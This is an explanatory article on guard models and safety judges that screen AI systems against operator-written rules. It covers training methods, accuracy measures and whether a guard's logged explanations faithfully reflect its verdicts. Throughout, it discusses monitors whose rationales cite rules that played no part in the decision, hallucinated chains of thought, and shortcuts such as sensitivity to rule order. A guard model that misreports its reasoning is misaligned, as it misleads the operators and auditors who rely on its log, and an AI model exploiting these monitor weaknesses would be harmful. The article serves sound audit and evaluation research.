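# Explainable and customisable guard models: can a safety judge be audited against the rules it claims to apply?

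## What a guard model is and what checking it against its rules would require

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels what people send to an AI system, and what the system answers or does, as allowed or not allowed. Companies run guards alongside chatbots and other products built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Most guards are also language models, often much smaller than the model they screen, that engineers have trained further on labelled examples. Older guards apply a list of harms that their developer chose in advance. Newer ones accept rules that the company using them has written, and some explain each decision. The company can log the rule, decision and explanation, and later show the log to an auditor as evidence that it enforced its rules. The log is good evidence of this only if the guard actually used the rules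 to make its decisions.

### Where a guard sits and what it returns

A guard model can check the user's message before it reaches the main model, or check the main model's answer before it reaches the user. Many systems do both. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, treat the two checks as separate tasks for one model, reasoning that users mostly ask for help and AI systems mostly give it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and is told to go to the zoo and steal one. The answer falls under criminal planning even though the question is harmless.

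Meta's Llama Guard takes as input a numbered list of categories describing what each permits and forbids, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI system, the conversation, and the output format. It returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word also gives a score for how strongly the model tends towards that verdict.

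The system around the guard determines what happens after the verdict. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes three arrangements. In the first, the guard returns only a label, and the system answers every flagged message with a stock refusal. In the second, the guard adds a written reason to the label, but the user still gets the refusal. In the third, which the paper proposes, the system doesn't block the message. It places the guard's label and explanation before the user's query, and the main model uses them as advice when it answers. In this arrangement the explanation itself affects the answer, whatever its relation to the label, because the main model acts on it.

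### Whose rules the guard applies

Suppose a company has the rule "Staff and software must delete customer data within 90 days." An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) manages the company's database, and its activity report shows that it has kept one former customer's records for 400 days. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a legal principle. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets organisations keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, so a company that wants to check this automatically has to turn the principle into a numerical time limit.

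A fixed-taxonomy guard cannot check the company's rule, because its developer trained it on one set of harm categories, such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, and it never receives the rule as input. It might still flag the 400-day case because the case resembles privacy violations in its training data, but it would do the same for a company that allows 500 days. A policy-conditioned guard receives the rules, called the policy, as text with each case, so the company can change 90 to 60 without retraining the guard. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for policy-conditioned guards, classifies WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard as fixed-taxonomy models and DynaGuard and FlexGuard as user-configurable.

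The line between the two types is not sharp. Zhang and colleagues class Llama Guard as fixed, but it receives its categories as text, and Inan and colleagues say that users can replace them with their own without retraining the model. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a system in between, which lets a customer switch categories such as political content on and off for each request. For an audit, whether the guard's input contained the words of the rule matters more than which type the guard is called. If the input did not contain them, the verdict cannot depend on them, and Sadhu and colleagues accordingly treat this as a limit on what fixed-taxonomy guards are for. An auditor can learn nothing from this limit about guards that do receive the rule.

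A safety judge, which does similar work to a guard model, is a language model that scores the behaviour of other AI systems against a written policy, usually after the event and as part of a test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the judge reads the policy and an agent's trajectory (the step-by-step record of what the agent did) and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers then treat these verdicts as correct and use them to rank models. A judge's mistakes therefore affect the figures people use to decide whether to release a system, while a guard's mistake affects one conversation. Checking either one against its rules poses the same problem, since both take a rule and a case and return a verdict.

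### Three forms of explanation

The shortest explanation a guard model can give is a citation, either a category code, as in the second line of Llama Guard's output, or the number of a rule in the company's policy. SafePyramid requires models to list every rule that a conversation violates. Citations are easy to score because software can compare the list with the right answer. But a citation such as "rule 7" doesn't explain how the rule applies to the case.

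A written rationale fills that gap with a sentence or a paragraph, such as "The agent kept the records for 400 days, and the limit is 90." Huang and colleagues prefer free text to detailed category labels because one message can raise several concerns, which a single label would hide. Researchers call a rationale written before the verdict a chain of thought, and one written after it a post-hoc rationale. A language model produces each word from the words before it, so only a rationale written before the verdict could have influenced it.

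Highlighting is the third form. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a small guard with two classifiers that share a language encoder. One labels the whole prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other picks out the words that justify the label. The encoder reads each word in context, so LEG can treat "kill" as unsafe in "How to kill someone?" but not in "How to kill a computer process?" In the retention case, LEG might highlight "400 days". It could not show the comparison with 90, because 90 appears in the rule and LEG marks only words in the prompt.

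### Measuring how often the verdict is right

Guard developers report a handful of standard measures. Take 1,000 messages, of which 50 break the rules and 950 do not. The guard gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system counts the message as a violation. In OpenGuardrails the score comes from the two raw numbers, z_safe and z_unsafe, that the model assigns to its possible first words:

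p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The verdict is "unsafe" when p_unsafe reaches the threshold. The figures below are invented, and they show one guard at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 20 |
| Permitted messages flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Permitted messages let through | 855 | 931 |
| Recall | 40/50 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |
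| False-positive rate | 95/950 = 10% | 19/950 = 2% |
| Precision | 40/135 = 30% | 30/49 = 61% |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 96.1% |

Recall is the share of violations that the guard catches. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted messages that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. At the lower threshold, seven in ten flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 10%, because permitted messages outnumber violations nineteen to one. If 500 of the 1,000 messages were violations, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 89%. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where violations are rare.

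F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead here because a guard that never flagged anything would score 95%, higher than the 89.5% in the table.

All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the share of all possible pairs of one violation and one permitted message in which the violation has the higher score, with ties counting half. Here, 50 violations and 950 permitted messages make 47,500 pairs, so a count of 42,750 would give an AUROC of 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A guard with a high AUROC can still miss most violations if its threshold is set too high, so a reader needs both kinds of measure.

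Each of them compares the guard's verdicts with the right answers while the rule stays the same, which doesn't show how the guard reached those verdicts. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verdict Without the Rule* that a correct verdict reached without using the rule looks identical to one that needed it. For example, a guard that had learned only that long retention periods tend to be bad would get the 400-day case right every time.

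### Plausible and faithful explanations

Reading a guard model's explanation may not show why it reached its verdict, because an explanation can cite a rule that played no part in the decision. For example, an official who grants licences might be annoyed by something in an application and decide within seconds to refuse it. He then searches the rulebook for a clause that fits. Clause 14 requires two references from the last five years, and one of the applicant's references is six years old, so he writes, "I refuse this application under clause 14."

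Clause 14 had no part in the decision, even though every word of the letter is true. The clause exists, the reference is too old, and the refusal may even be right. But had the reference been recent, he would have kept looking until he found another clause, and he gives licences to applicants he likes whose references are just as old. A supervisor who checked the letter against the rulebook would approve it, however carefully she read it. To discover that the clause played no part, she would need other evidence, such as his other files or his response to the same application with a newer reference.

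Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for two properties of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the decision. The official's letter is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a courtroom version in which a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in such a setting.

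Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not rate the faithfulness of explanations by reading them, a rule that many evaluations of guards would fail. Raters who don't know how the model decides can only rate how convincing an explanation sounds, and if they did know, they wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

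A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when the model writes it before the verdict. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that reasoning text often lays out a valid path to the answer, which convinces readers, but may still omit factors that influenced the model. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and have to test faithfulness through proxies. Each proxy has its own assumptions, so conclusions can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and a single counterexample shows that a method is not perfectly faithful. An operator needs to know whether the explanation is faithful enough for the way they use it.

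### What a log entry would have to satisfy

Developers offer explanations for this use. Islam and Surdeanu write that auditors may need to check the rationale behind a blocked prompt against organisational policy or the law. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says developers can review the model's chain of thought to understand how it reaches its decisions. In the retention case, the log entry might consist of the 90-day rule, the verdict "unsafe", and the rationale "The agent kept the records for 400 days, and the limit is 90."

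To apply the rule here is to find the retention period in the case, find the limit in the rule, and compare them. The entry is evidence that the guard did this only if the guard would have been less likely to produce the same entry without doing it. That requires four things:

1. The verdict depends on the rule.
2. The verdict does not depend on the rule's wording.
3. The explanation, the rule and the verdict agree.
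4. The explanation describes what produced the verdict.

A guard's verdict depends on the rule if the verdict changes when the rule changes in a way that alters the right answer. If the company raises its limit from 90 to 500 days, the guard should allow the 400-day case. Deleting the rule is a less decisive test, because a guard might compare 400 with 90 when it has the rule, fall back on general ideas about privacy when it doesn't, and flag the case both times. Sadhu and colleagues, who do delete rules, caution that an unchanged verdict does not by itself prove that a model ignored the rule.

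Independence from wording means that rewording a rule without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. "No one may keep customer data for more than 90 days" imposes the same limit as the original sentence, so the verdict on the 400-day case should stay the same. If it changes, the logged verdict reflects how the rule was worded rather than what it requires. This condition is worthless without the previous one because, as Weng and colleagues point out, a judge that ignored the policy would also meet it. They call the combined property policy invariance, meaning that verdicts stay the same when the policy is reworded and move in the expected direction when it becomes stricter or more lenient.

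The label, the rationale and the policy can be inconsistent in several ways. The guard may label a message harmful and then explain why it is harmless, a contradiction that Huang and colleagues tried to remove through training. It may cite a 30-day limit that is not in the policy. Or the label and the rationale may match but both be wrong under the rule, as when a guard passes the 400-day case because "the company needs the records". An auditor can check for all of these errors in the log, without access to the guard, and would find none of them in the official's letter.

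The hardest requirement to establish is that the explanation describes what produced the verdict, and meeting the other three does not guarantee it. For example, a guard might have learned to flag any case about data whenever the accompanying rule sounds strict. It would flag the 400-day case under any phrasing of "must delete within 90 days" and pass it under "may keep data as long as it is useful". Its verdict would depend on the rule, survive rewording, and match a rationale about 400 and 90. Yet the guard would not have compared the numbers, and under the 90-day rule it would also flag records that were ten days old. If the rationale does describe the decision, however, the verdict must have depended on the limit. An auditor can therefore test the first three conditions from outside and reject the log if any of them fails, but passing all three does not show that the fourth is met.

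Faithfulness can also be tested by prediction. If the guard flagged the case because 400 exceeds 90, a reader of the rationale should be able to predict that it will pass records kept for 60 days, flag records kept for 95, and give the same verdict whatever the customer's name. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a procedure of this kind, called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation but not the model, and try to predict its decision. The imaginary guard that reacts to strict-sounding rules would fail at 60 days, because it would flag those records too. Success is harder to interpret, since a reader who knows the rule could make the same predictions without the rationale. The predictions support the explanation only if they are better than those of someone who saw only the rule and the case.

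## How guards are trained to follow rules written by their users

A guard model can receive a policy as text and still make no use of it. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the fixed-taxonomy guard Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a public test set in which every example comes with user-written rules. The larger version of Qwen3Guard caught six of the 267 violations. The rules were in its input each time, but it had not been trained to base its verdicts on them.

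OpenAI explains that the developers of an ordinary classifier label thousands of examples under one policy, and the classifier learns what the flagged examples have in common without seeing the policy. Adding the policy to the input would not teach it to follow the policy, because the labels would be the same whether or not the classifier used it. To get a guard that follows supplied rules, developers have to train it on examples where using the rules gives better answers than ignoring them.

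### Reasoning from the policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download and run. Both are further-trained versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's general-purpose open models. The larger has 117 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, according to its download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active.

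The method comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. In training, the model received a policy and a piece of content, reasoned about them and gave a label. If the label matched a human expert's judgement, the model earned a reward, which made similar responses more likely. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to the judgement. But the reward was for the label, so reasoning that misread the policy and still reached the right label would have earned it too. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company did not directly reward or penalise the content of gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought.

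OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the open-source moderation software organisation ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), describes how to structure the prompt. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the content to judge in the user message. The guide recommends four parts for the policy: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short examples near the boundary. For the 90-day retention rule, a definition might settle whether backups count as customer data, and the examples might include records kept for 89 and 91 days. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 works best.

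The model writes its chain of thought in a reasoning channel and its verdict in an output channel, in whatever format the developer asked for. The output can be a single digit or a record with the numbers of the violated rules and a short rationale. The guide advises developers to have the model decide first and then justify the decision, and its sample record puts the verdict first and the rationale last. A company that logs only the output channel therefore keeps a rationale written after the verdict and loses the chain of thought.

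OpenAI tested the models in three ways, with these results (all in per cent):

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

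For the first column, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under all of them. The 46.3% score therefore understates the model's accuracy on each policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, the score would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. Still, a company that logged its verdicts this way, on cases as hard as OpenAI's, would have at least one wrong label in more than half of its entries. According to the user guide, each added policy also reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

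The extra training raised the multi-policy score over that of gpt-oss by 14 points for the larger model and 12 for the smaller, but raised F1 on the two public sets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. One likely reason is that a general sense of what is toxic or harmful is enough to judge much of the content in the public sets. For the 2022 set, which OpenAI had published itself, it used its own internal policies. For ToxicChat, which consists of user queries to a chatbot, it used a short hand-written prompt. OpenAI did not change a rule and retest the same content in any of the three tests, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether a model applies the policy or has learned what OpenAI's experts usually flag.

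OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, so a company with a complex risk and enough data may prefer to train one. The model is also slow and expensive to run. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines, but safety reasoning has still taken up as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

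OpenAI and ROOST make strong claims about the model's reasoning. According to the user guide, the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made", and its separate reasoning channel is critical for teams that need to audit decisions. The guide also describes how Osprey, ROOST's rules engine, can log the policy category and the model's rationale so that decisions remain auditable. According to the download page, the reasoning makes debugging easier and increases trust in policy decisions, but the raw chain of thought is meant for developers and safety practitioners, not general users.

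The technical report warns that, because OpenAI did not restrict the chains of thought, they can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. The report does not say how often this happens, so a company that relies on the log would have to measure it.

A model trained this way also keeps leanings from its earlier training. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* describes a community project that gives gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without any policy, to find out which it labels "good". Such leanings can produce correct verdicts when the policy happens to agree with them.

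### Contradictory labels

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard with 9 billion parameters, trained with a method meant to make such leanings useless. In this method, called contradictory example training, each training item consists of a policy, a piece of content and a label. The same content appears many times with different policies, and its label changes when the policy requires it.

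Take an invented policy that forbids calls to deny people housing because of their race, religion, disability or immigration status. A second policy is identical except that it leaves out immigration status. Three posts then get these labels:

| Post | Immigration status protected | Immigration status not protected |
|---|---|---|
| "Landlords should stop renting to immigrants" | Violation | Allowed |
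| "Landlords should stop renting to Catholics" | Violation | Violation |
| "Landlords should stop renting to students" | Allowed | Allowed |

A guard that has memorised a judgement for each post gives the same answer in both columns. It therefore gets the post about immigrants wrong in one of them, but it can get everything else right and score five out of six. Contradictory labels penalise memorising only on content whose label changes, so a training set in which few labels change would do little to discourage it.

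Chakrabarti and colleagues produced the variants in two rounds. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and then four others, ranging from very permissive to very strict, each in different words. For some of the subjects, they then made three to five small edits to each of the five policies, such as removing one protected group. This gave 15 to 25 variants per subject, and they relabelled the same content under each.

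When policies differ mainly in strictness, a guard can do well by estimating how severe a post is and how strict the policy sounds, without checking any definition. The small edits matter because they counter this shortcut. The two housing policies above sound equally strict, so the guard has to check whether immigrants are on the list. The training data gave less protection against the shortcut for subjects that did not get small edits.

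The method also needs policies that give one clear answer for each post, since a guard can fall back on general ideas of offensiveness when a policy is vague. To find vague passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a labelling tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both wordings. The researchers reviewed the posts that received different labels, clarified the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

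This procedure saved a great deal of human labelling, but people looked mainly at disagreements, so an error that SafetyKit made under both wordings could enter the training data as a correct label. The researchers also left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many company policies contain such criteria, and CoPE's results provide little evidence of how well it applies them.

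On posts and policy variants kept out of training, CoPE reached an F1 of 91% for hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI. The two tied at 88% on self-harm. CoPE's lowest score was 73%, on harassment, where GPT-4o scored 30%. These are good results for a small model, but the held-out policies came from the same process as the training policies and resemble them. On ETHOS, a hate speech test from other researchers, CoPE scored 84%. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are built around their own fixed categories, scored 83% and 82%, so a high score on ETHOS is weak evidence that a guard follows the policy it is given.

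Chakrabarti and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their training can produce "true policy interpretation rather than policy memorization". That conclusion would need a well-defined measure of how steerable a classifier is, and they acknowledge that the field has none. An auditor would have less to examine with CoPE than with gpt-oss-safeguard, because CoPE outputs a single digit and no explanation. Its developers plan to add explanations by including them in the training data.

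### Counterfactual pairs and rewards

CoPE's training data pairs the same content with different policies. Feng and colleagues vary both the policy and the content to train AdaGuard, a guard released in September 2026 that checks the recorded behaviour of AI agents. Their dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Each example's answer is an explanation followed by a list of every violated rule, or the code NR if there are none.

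The dataset contains three kinds of variation, which the retention case can illustrate. Suppose the 90-day limit is rule 7 and the agent has kept a record for 400 days, so the right answer is "7". A policy counterfactual changes only the rule. If the limit is raised to 500 days, for example, the answer becomes NR. The answer is also NR in a behavioural counterfactual where the limit stays at 90 days but the agent has kept the record for only 60. A structural change moves or renumbers the rule without changing its meaning, so if rule 7 becomes rule 12, the answer becomes "12".

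Each variation exposes a different shortcut. The policy counterfactual catches a guard that flags long retention under any rule, and the behavioural counterfactual catches one that responds only to how strict a rule sounds. Renumbering the rules reveals whether a guard has learned to associate the number 7 with data retention. Requiring a full list also catches guards that flag the right case under the wrong rule, an error that a label of "unsafe" would hide.

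Training starts from Qwen3Guard, the model that caught six violations on DynaBench, in three sizes. In the first stage AdaGuard learns to imitate the reference answers. The second stage, which Feng and colleagues call SafePO, is reinforcement learning with a reward that gives partial credit. Write P for the guard's list of violated rules and G for the correct list. Two scores between 0 and 1 measure how well they match:

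F_set = 2 × (number of rules in both lists) / (length of P + length of G)

F_seq = 2 × (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of P + length of G)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of rules that appears in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed. The reward is then:

- 1 if P and G are identical
- 0.8 + 0.15 × F_seq if the rules are right but in the wrong order
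- −0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq if any rule is missing or wrongly included
- −1 if the answer is malformed or cites a rule that is not in the policy

Suppose the agent violated rules 2, 5 and 9 of a twelve-rule policy. Some possible answers would earn the following:

| Guard's answer | F_set | F_seq | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 2, 9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2, 5, 9, 11 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
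| 2, 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| NR | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2, 5, 40 | – | – | −1 |

Under this reward, the answer "2, 5" loses half a point for leaving out rule 9. A reward based only on the verdict would give it full marks, since the agent did break the policy. Imperfect answers also lose up to 0.05 if they are long.

For each example, the guard writes eight answers. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If seven answers are "2, 5" and one is "2, 5, 9", the average reward is 0.56, so the complete answer becomes more likely and the other seven less likely.

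The explanation gets a third of the weight in this update, and the list of rules and its surrounding formatting get two thirds. Without fixed shares, a long explanation would outweigh a verdict of a few tokens. But the reward checks only that an explanation exists. If the guard correctly lists rules 2, 5 and 9 after an explanation that misstates all three, it still earns the full point, and training makes both the wrong explanation and the right list more likely. Feng and colleagues say that the reward does not verify whether the explanation is factually correct, and that neither the reference explanations nor the generated ones are verified accounts of the model's internal computation.

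The results (in per cent) depend heavily on the test set. "Exact" is the share of examples in which the guard listed precisely the right rules, and a dash means the guard returned no list.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety accuracy | AdaptiveSafety exact | DynaBench accuracy | DynaBench exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6 | 68.1 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
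| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | – | 80.1 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 52.7 | 83.1 | 82.9 |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each outscore the other on the test built by their own developers, AdaptiveSafety for AdaGuard and DynaBench for DynaGuard. The smallest AdaGuard gets 82.6% right on AdaptiveSafety, but on DynaBench it barely beats the 50.8% that a guard would score by never flagging anything. If it had learned a general ability to apply rules, much more of its accuracy should have carried over. The larger versions transfer better, and the 8B model stays accurate on long policies, scoring 88.4% on those with 51 to 100 rules.

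The reinforcement learning stage, SafePO, seems to have added little. For the 8B model, accuracy on AdaptiveSafety rose from 88.4% after imitation to 89.5% after SafePO, and exact matches on DynaBench rose from 67.4% to 70.7%. For the 4B model, accuracy fell slightly on both sets. These are single runs, and the evaluation code differed slightly between the two stages. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments that removed one component at a time, and nobody has measured how much of AdaGuard's accuracy came from the counterfactual pairs.

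### Did the training produce rule-following?

A test of SingGuard, a guard for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group, comes closer to an answer. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) also relabel content under edited policies, and they train the model to check the rules one by one, marking each as hit, not hit or not applicable. Their reward gives 0.8 for the right safe-or-unsafe verdict and 0.2 for naming the right rule. They report accuracy separately for 500 examples whose label stays the same under the supplied rules and 500 whose label changes. The comparison (in per cent) is with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size.

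| Label under default rules → supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe → safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 74.2 |

The average rose by almost ten points, but all of the gain came from content that the guard should flag. SingGuard was slightly worse than the general model at allowing content that the supplied rules permit. When a rule newly forbade something that the default rules allowed, SingGuard still missed 43% of the violations. Operators who write new rules need this case to work, and the average doesn't show how often it fails. Reasoning through the rules one by one in writing helped only a little. Without it, SingGuard averaged 72.0% and took 0.43 seconds per example instead of 7.28.

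These training methods give reason to expect that the guards will use the rules, but don't show that they do. Training strengthens whatever produces correct labels, including shortcuts. Contradictory labels and counterfactual pairs rule out the shortcuts their designers thought of, but others may remain. For example, if the edited policies in a dataset often permitted an action by adding the words "unless a manager has approved it", a guard could learn to pass any case whose policy contained those words. It would score well on a test set built the same way, but under a company's own policy it would wrongly pass a case in which the manager had refused.

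Overall accuracy cannot rule this out either. If a test consisted entirely of pairs in which changing the rule reverses the correct answer, a guard with 89.5% accuracy on single examples might get both halves right in as few as 79% of the pairs. In the other 21%, it would give the same verdict under both rules. To measure how often that happens, someone has to change the rule given to the trained guard and compare its two verdicts on the same case.

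## How reliability changes when rules are added, combined or exchanged

An operator can customise a guard's policy by adding rules, making rules interact, or exchanging the whole policy for another. The company with the 90-day limit on customer data adds a rule when it also forbids sending that data outside the company. Its rules interact if it exempts data under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve evidence for a court case) from the limit. It exchanges its policy if it buys a hospital and has to apply the hospital's rules, which require it to keep a 400-day-old record.

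A guard model can remain reliable under one of these changes but not another. Adding rules gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly reports a violation of any given rule in 1% of the cases that comply with that rule, and that these errors are independent. It would then flag 1% of fully compliant cases with one rule and 26% with thirty (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26), even though its error rate for each rule is unchanged.

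When rules interact, a guard can judge each one correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, a record kept for 400 days exceeds the 90-day limit, but the limit doesn't apply if the record is under a legal hold. Exchanging policies causes a different problem, because a guard may handle long lists and exceptions well only when they resemble the policies in its training data. It may keep flagging old records after switching to the hospital's policy.

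### Adding rules

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents the test set DynaBench and the guard DynaGuard. The researchers wanted to cover business rules outside the usual harm categories. Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". The paper cites a case in which Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

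The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined these into 40,000 training policies. For the test set, they planned each of 543 conversations by hand, describing how the chatbot breaks or keeps the policy. The test policies share no rules with the training policies. They are also longer, with a median of 10 rules compared with 4, and the longest test policy has 91.

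A conversation counts as a violation if it breaks any rule in the policy. To label the training data, GPT-4o judged each conversation against one rule at a time, because general language models judge best that way, and the researchers combined its answers. A guard has to reach the combined answer from the whole policy at once. DynaBench therefore tests whether a guard can make many fairly easy checks together. The general model Qwen3 becomes less accurate as policies grow from one rule to more than 40.

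The F1 scores (in per cent) show how little a guard's record on ordinary safety tests reveals about this ability:

| Model | Average of six safety tests | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1% even though the researchers gave it a custom category called "Policy Violations". To find out what made the difference, Hoover and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on different datasets. Training on safety data alone did little to help it apply other people's rules, raising its DynaBench score from 26.7% to 33.3%. Training on the same amount of DynaBench data raised the score to 75.4%.

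DynaGuard's verdicts also depend on the order of the rules. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) reordered the rules in GuardSet-X, another test set with supplied policies, and DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. An operator who inserts a new rule at the top of a list might therefore change verdicts on cases unrelated to that rule.

Li and colleagues also deleted the rule that an unsafe conversation had broken, which made "safe" the right answer. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in only 36% of these cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, which had no specialised training. They conclude that specialised training weakened the model's ability to reason about policies. That may be right, but they didn't compare DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-8B, the larger model it was trained from.

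The proposed remedy was LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail), a guard trained on constantly varying lists of rules. On a version of DynaBench with reordered and deleted rules, LPG got 72.2% right and DynaGuard-8B got 71.8%. The difference is too small to mean much, but LPG is half the size of DynaGuard-8B.

### Making rules interact

Zhang and colleagues criticise DynaBench as a test of safety policies because many of its rules concern style, such as "Never use emojis", and because a guard only has to report that some rule was broken. Their benchmark, SafePyramid (June 2026), pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty and requires the guard to list every rule the conversation breaks.

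At level 0, a policy has about 16 rules that the guard can judge independently. Some are decisive rules, meaning the conversation contains enough evidence to tell whether the chatbot broke them. The others are distractor rules, which concern the same topic, but nothing in the conversation triggers them. For example, a rule against publishing someone's real-time whereabouts is a distractor if the user asks about location data and the chatbot never suggests publishing any.

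Level 1 adds exceptions and conditional rules, bringing the total to about 29 rules. An exception waives another rule in some circumstances and may impose a requirement of its own. A conditional rule makes another rule stricter. In one of the benchmark's examples, a research project that involves location data needs written consent, so conduct that would otherwise comply becomes a violation without it. Level 2 has about 33 rules and keeps this structure, but rewrites the policy in invented concepts that the guard has to learn from the policy itself.

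The company's retention policy can show why the full list matters. Suppose it contains these two rules:

- Rule 7: Staff and software must delete customer data within 90 days.
- Rule 8: Rule 7 does not apply to data under a legal hold. Staff and software must move such data to the legal archive.

An agent has kept a customer's records for 400 days. They are under a legal hold, but the agent has left them in the ordinary database. Rule 8 waives rule 7, but the agent has broken rule 8 by not moving the records, so the correct answer is "unsafe, rule 8". Rule disagreement is the number of rules the guard wrongly lists or leaves out, divided by the number of rules in either its list or the correct one. Possible answers would score as follows.

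| Guard's answer | Safe-or-unsafe verdict | Exact match | Rule disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, rule 8 | Right | Right | 0/1 = 0% |
| Unsafe, rules 7 and 8 | Right | Wrong | 1/2 = 50% |
| Unsafe, rule 7 | Right | Wrong | 2/2 = 100% |
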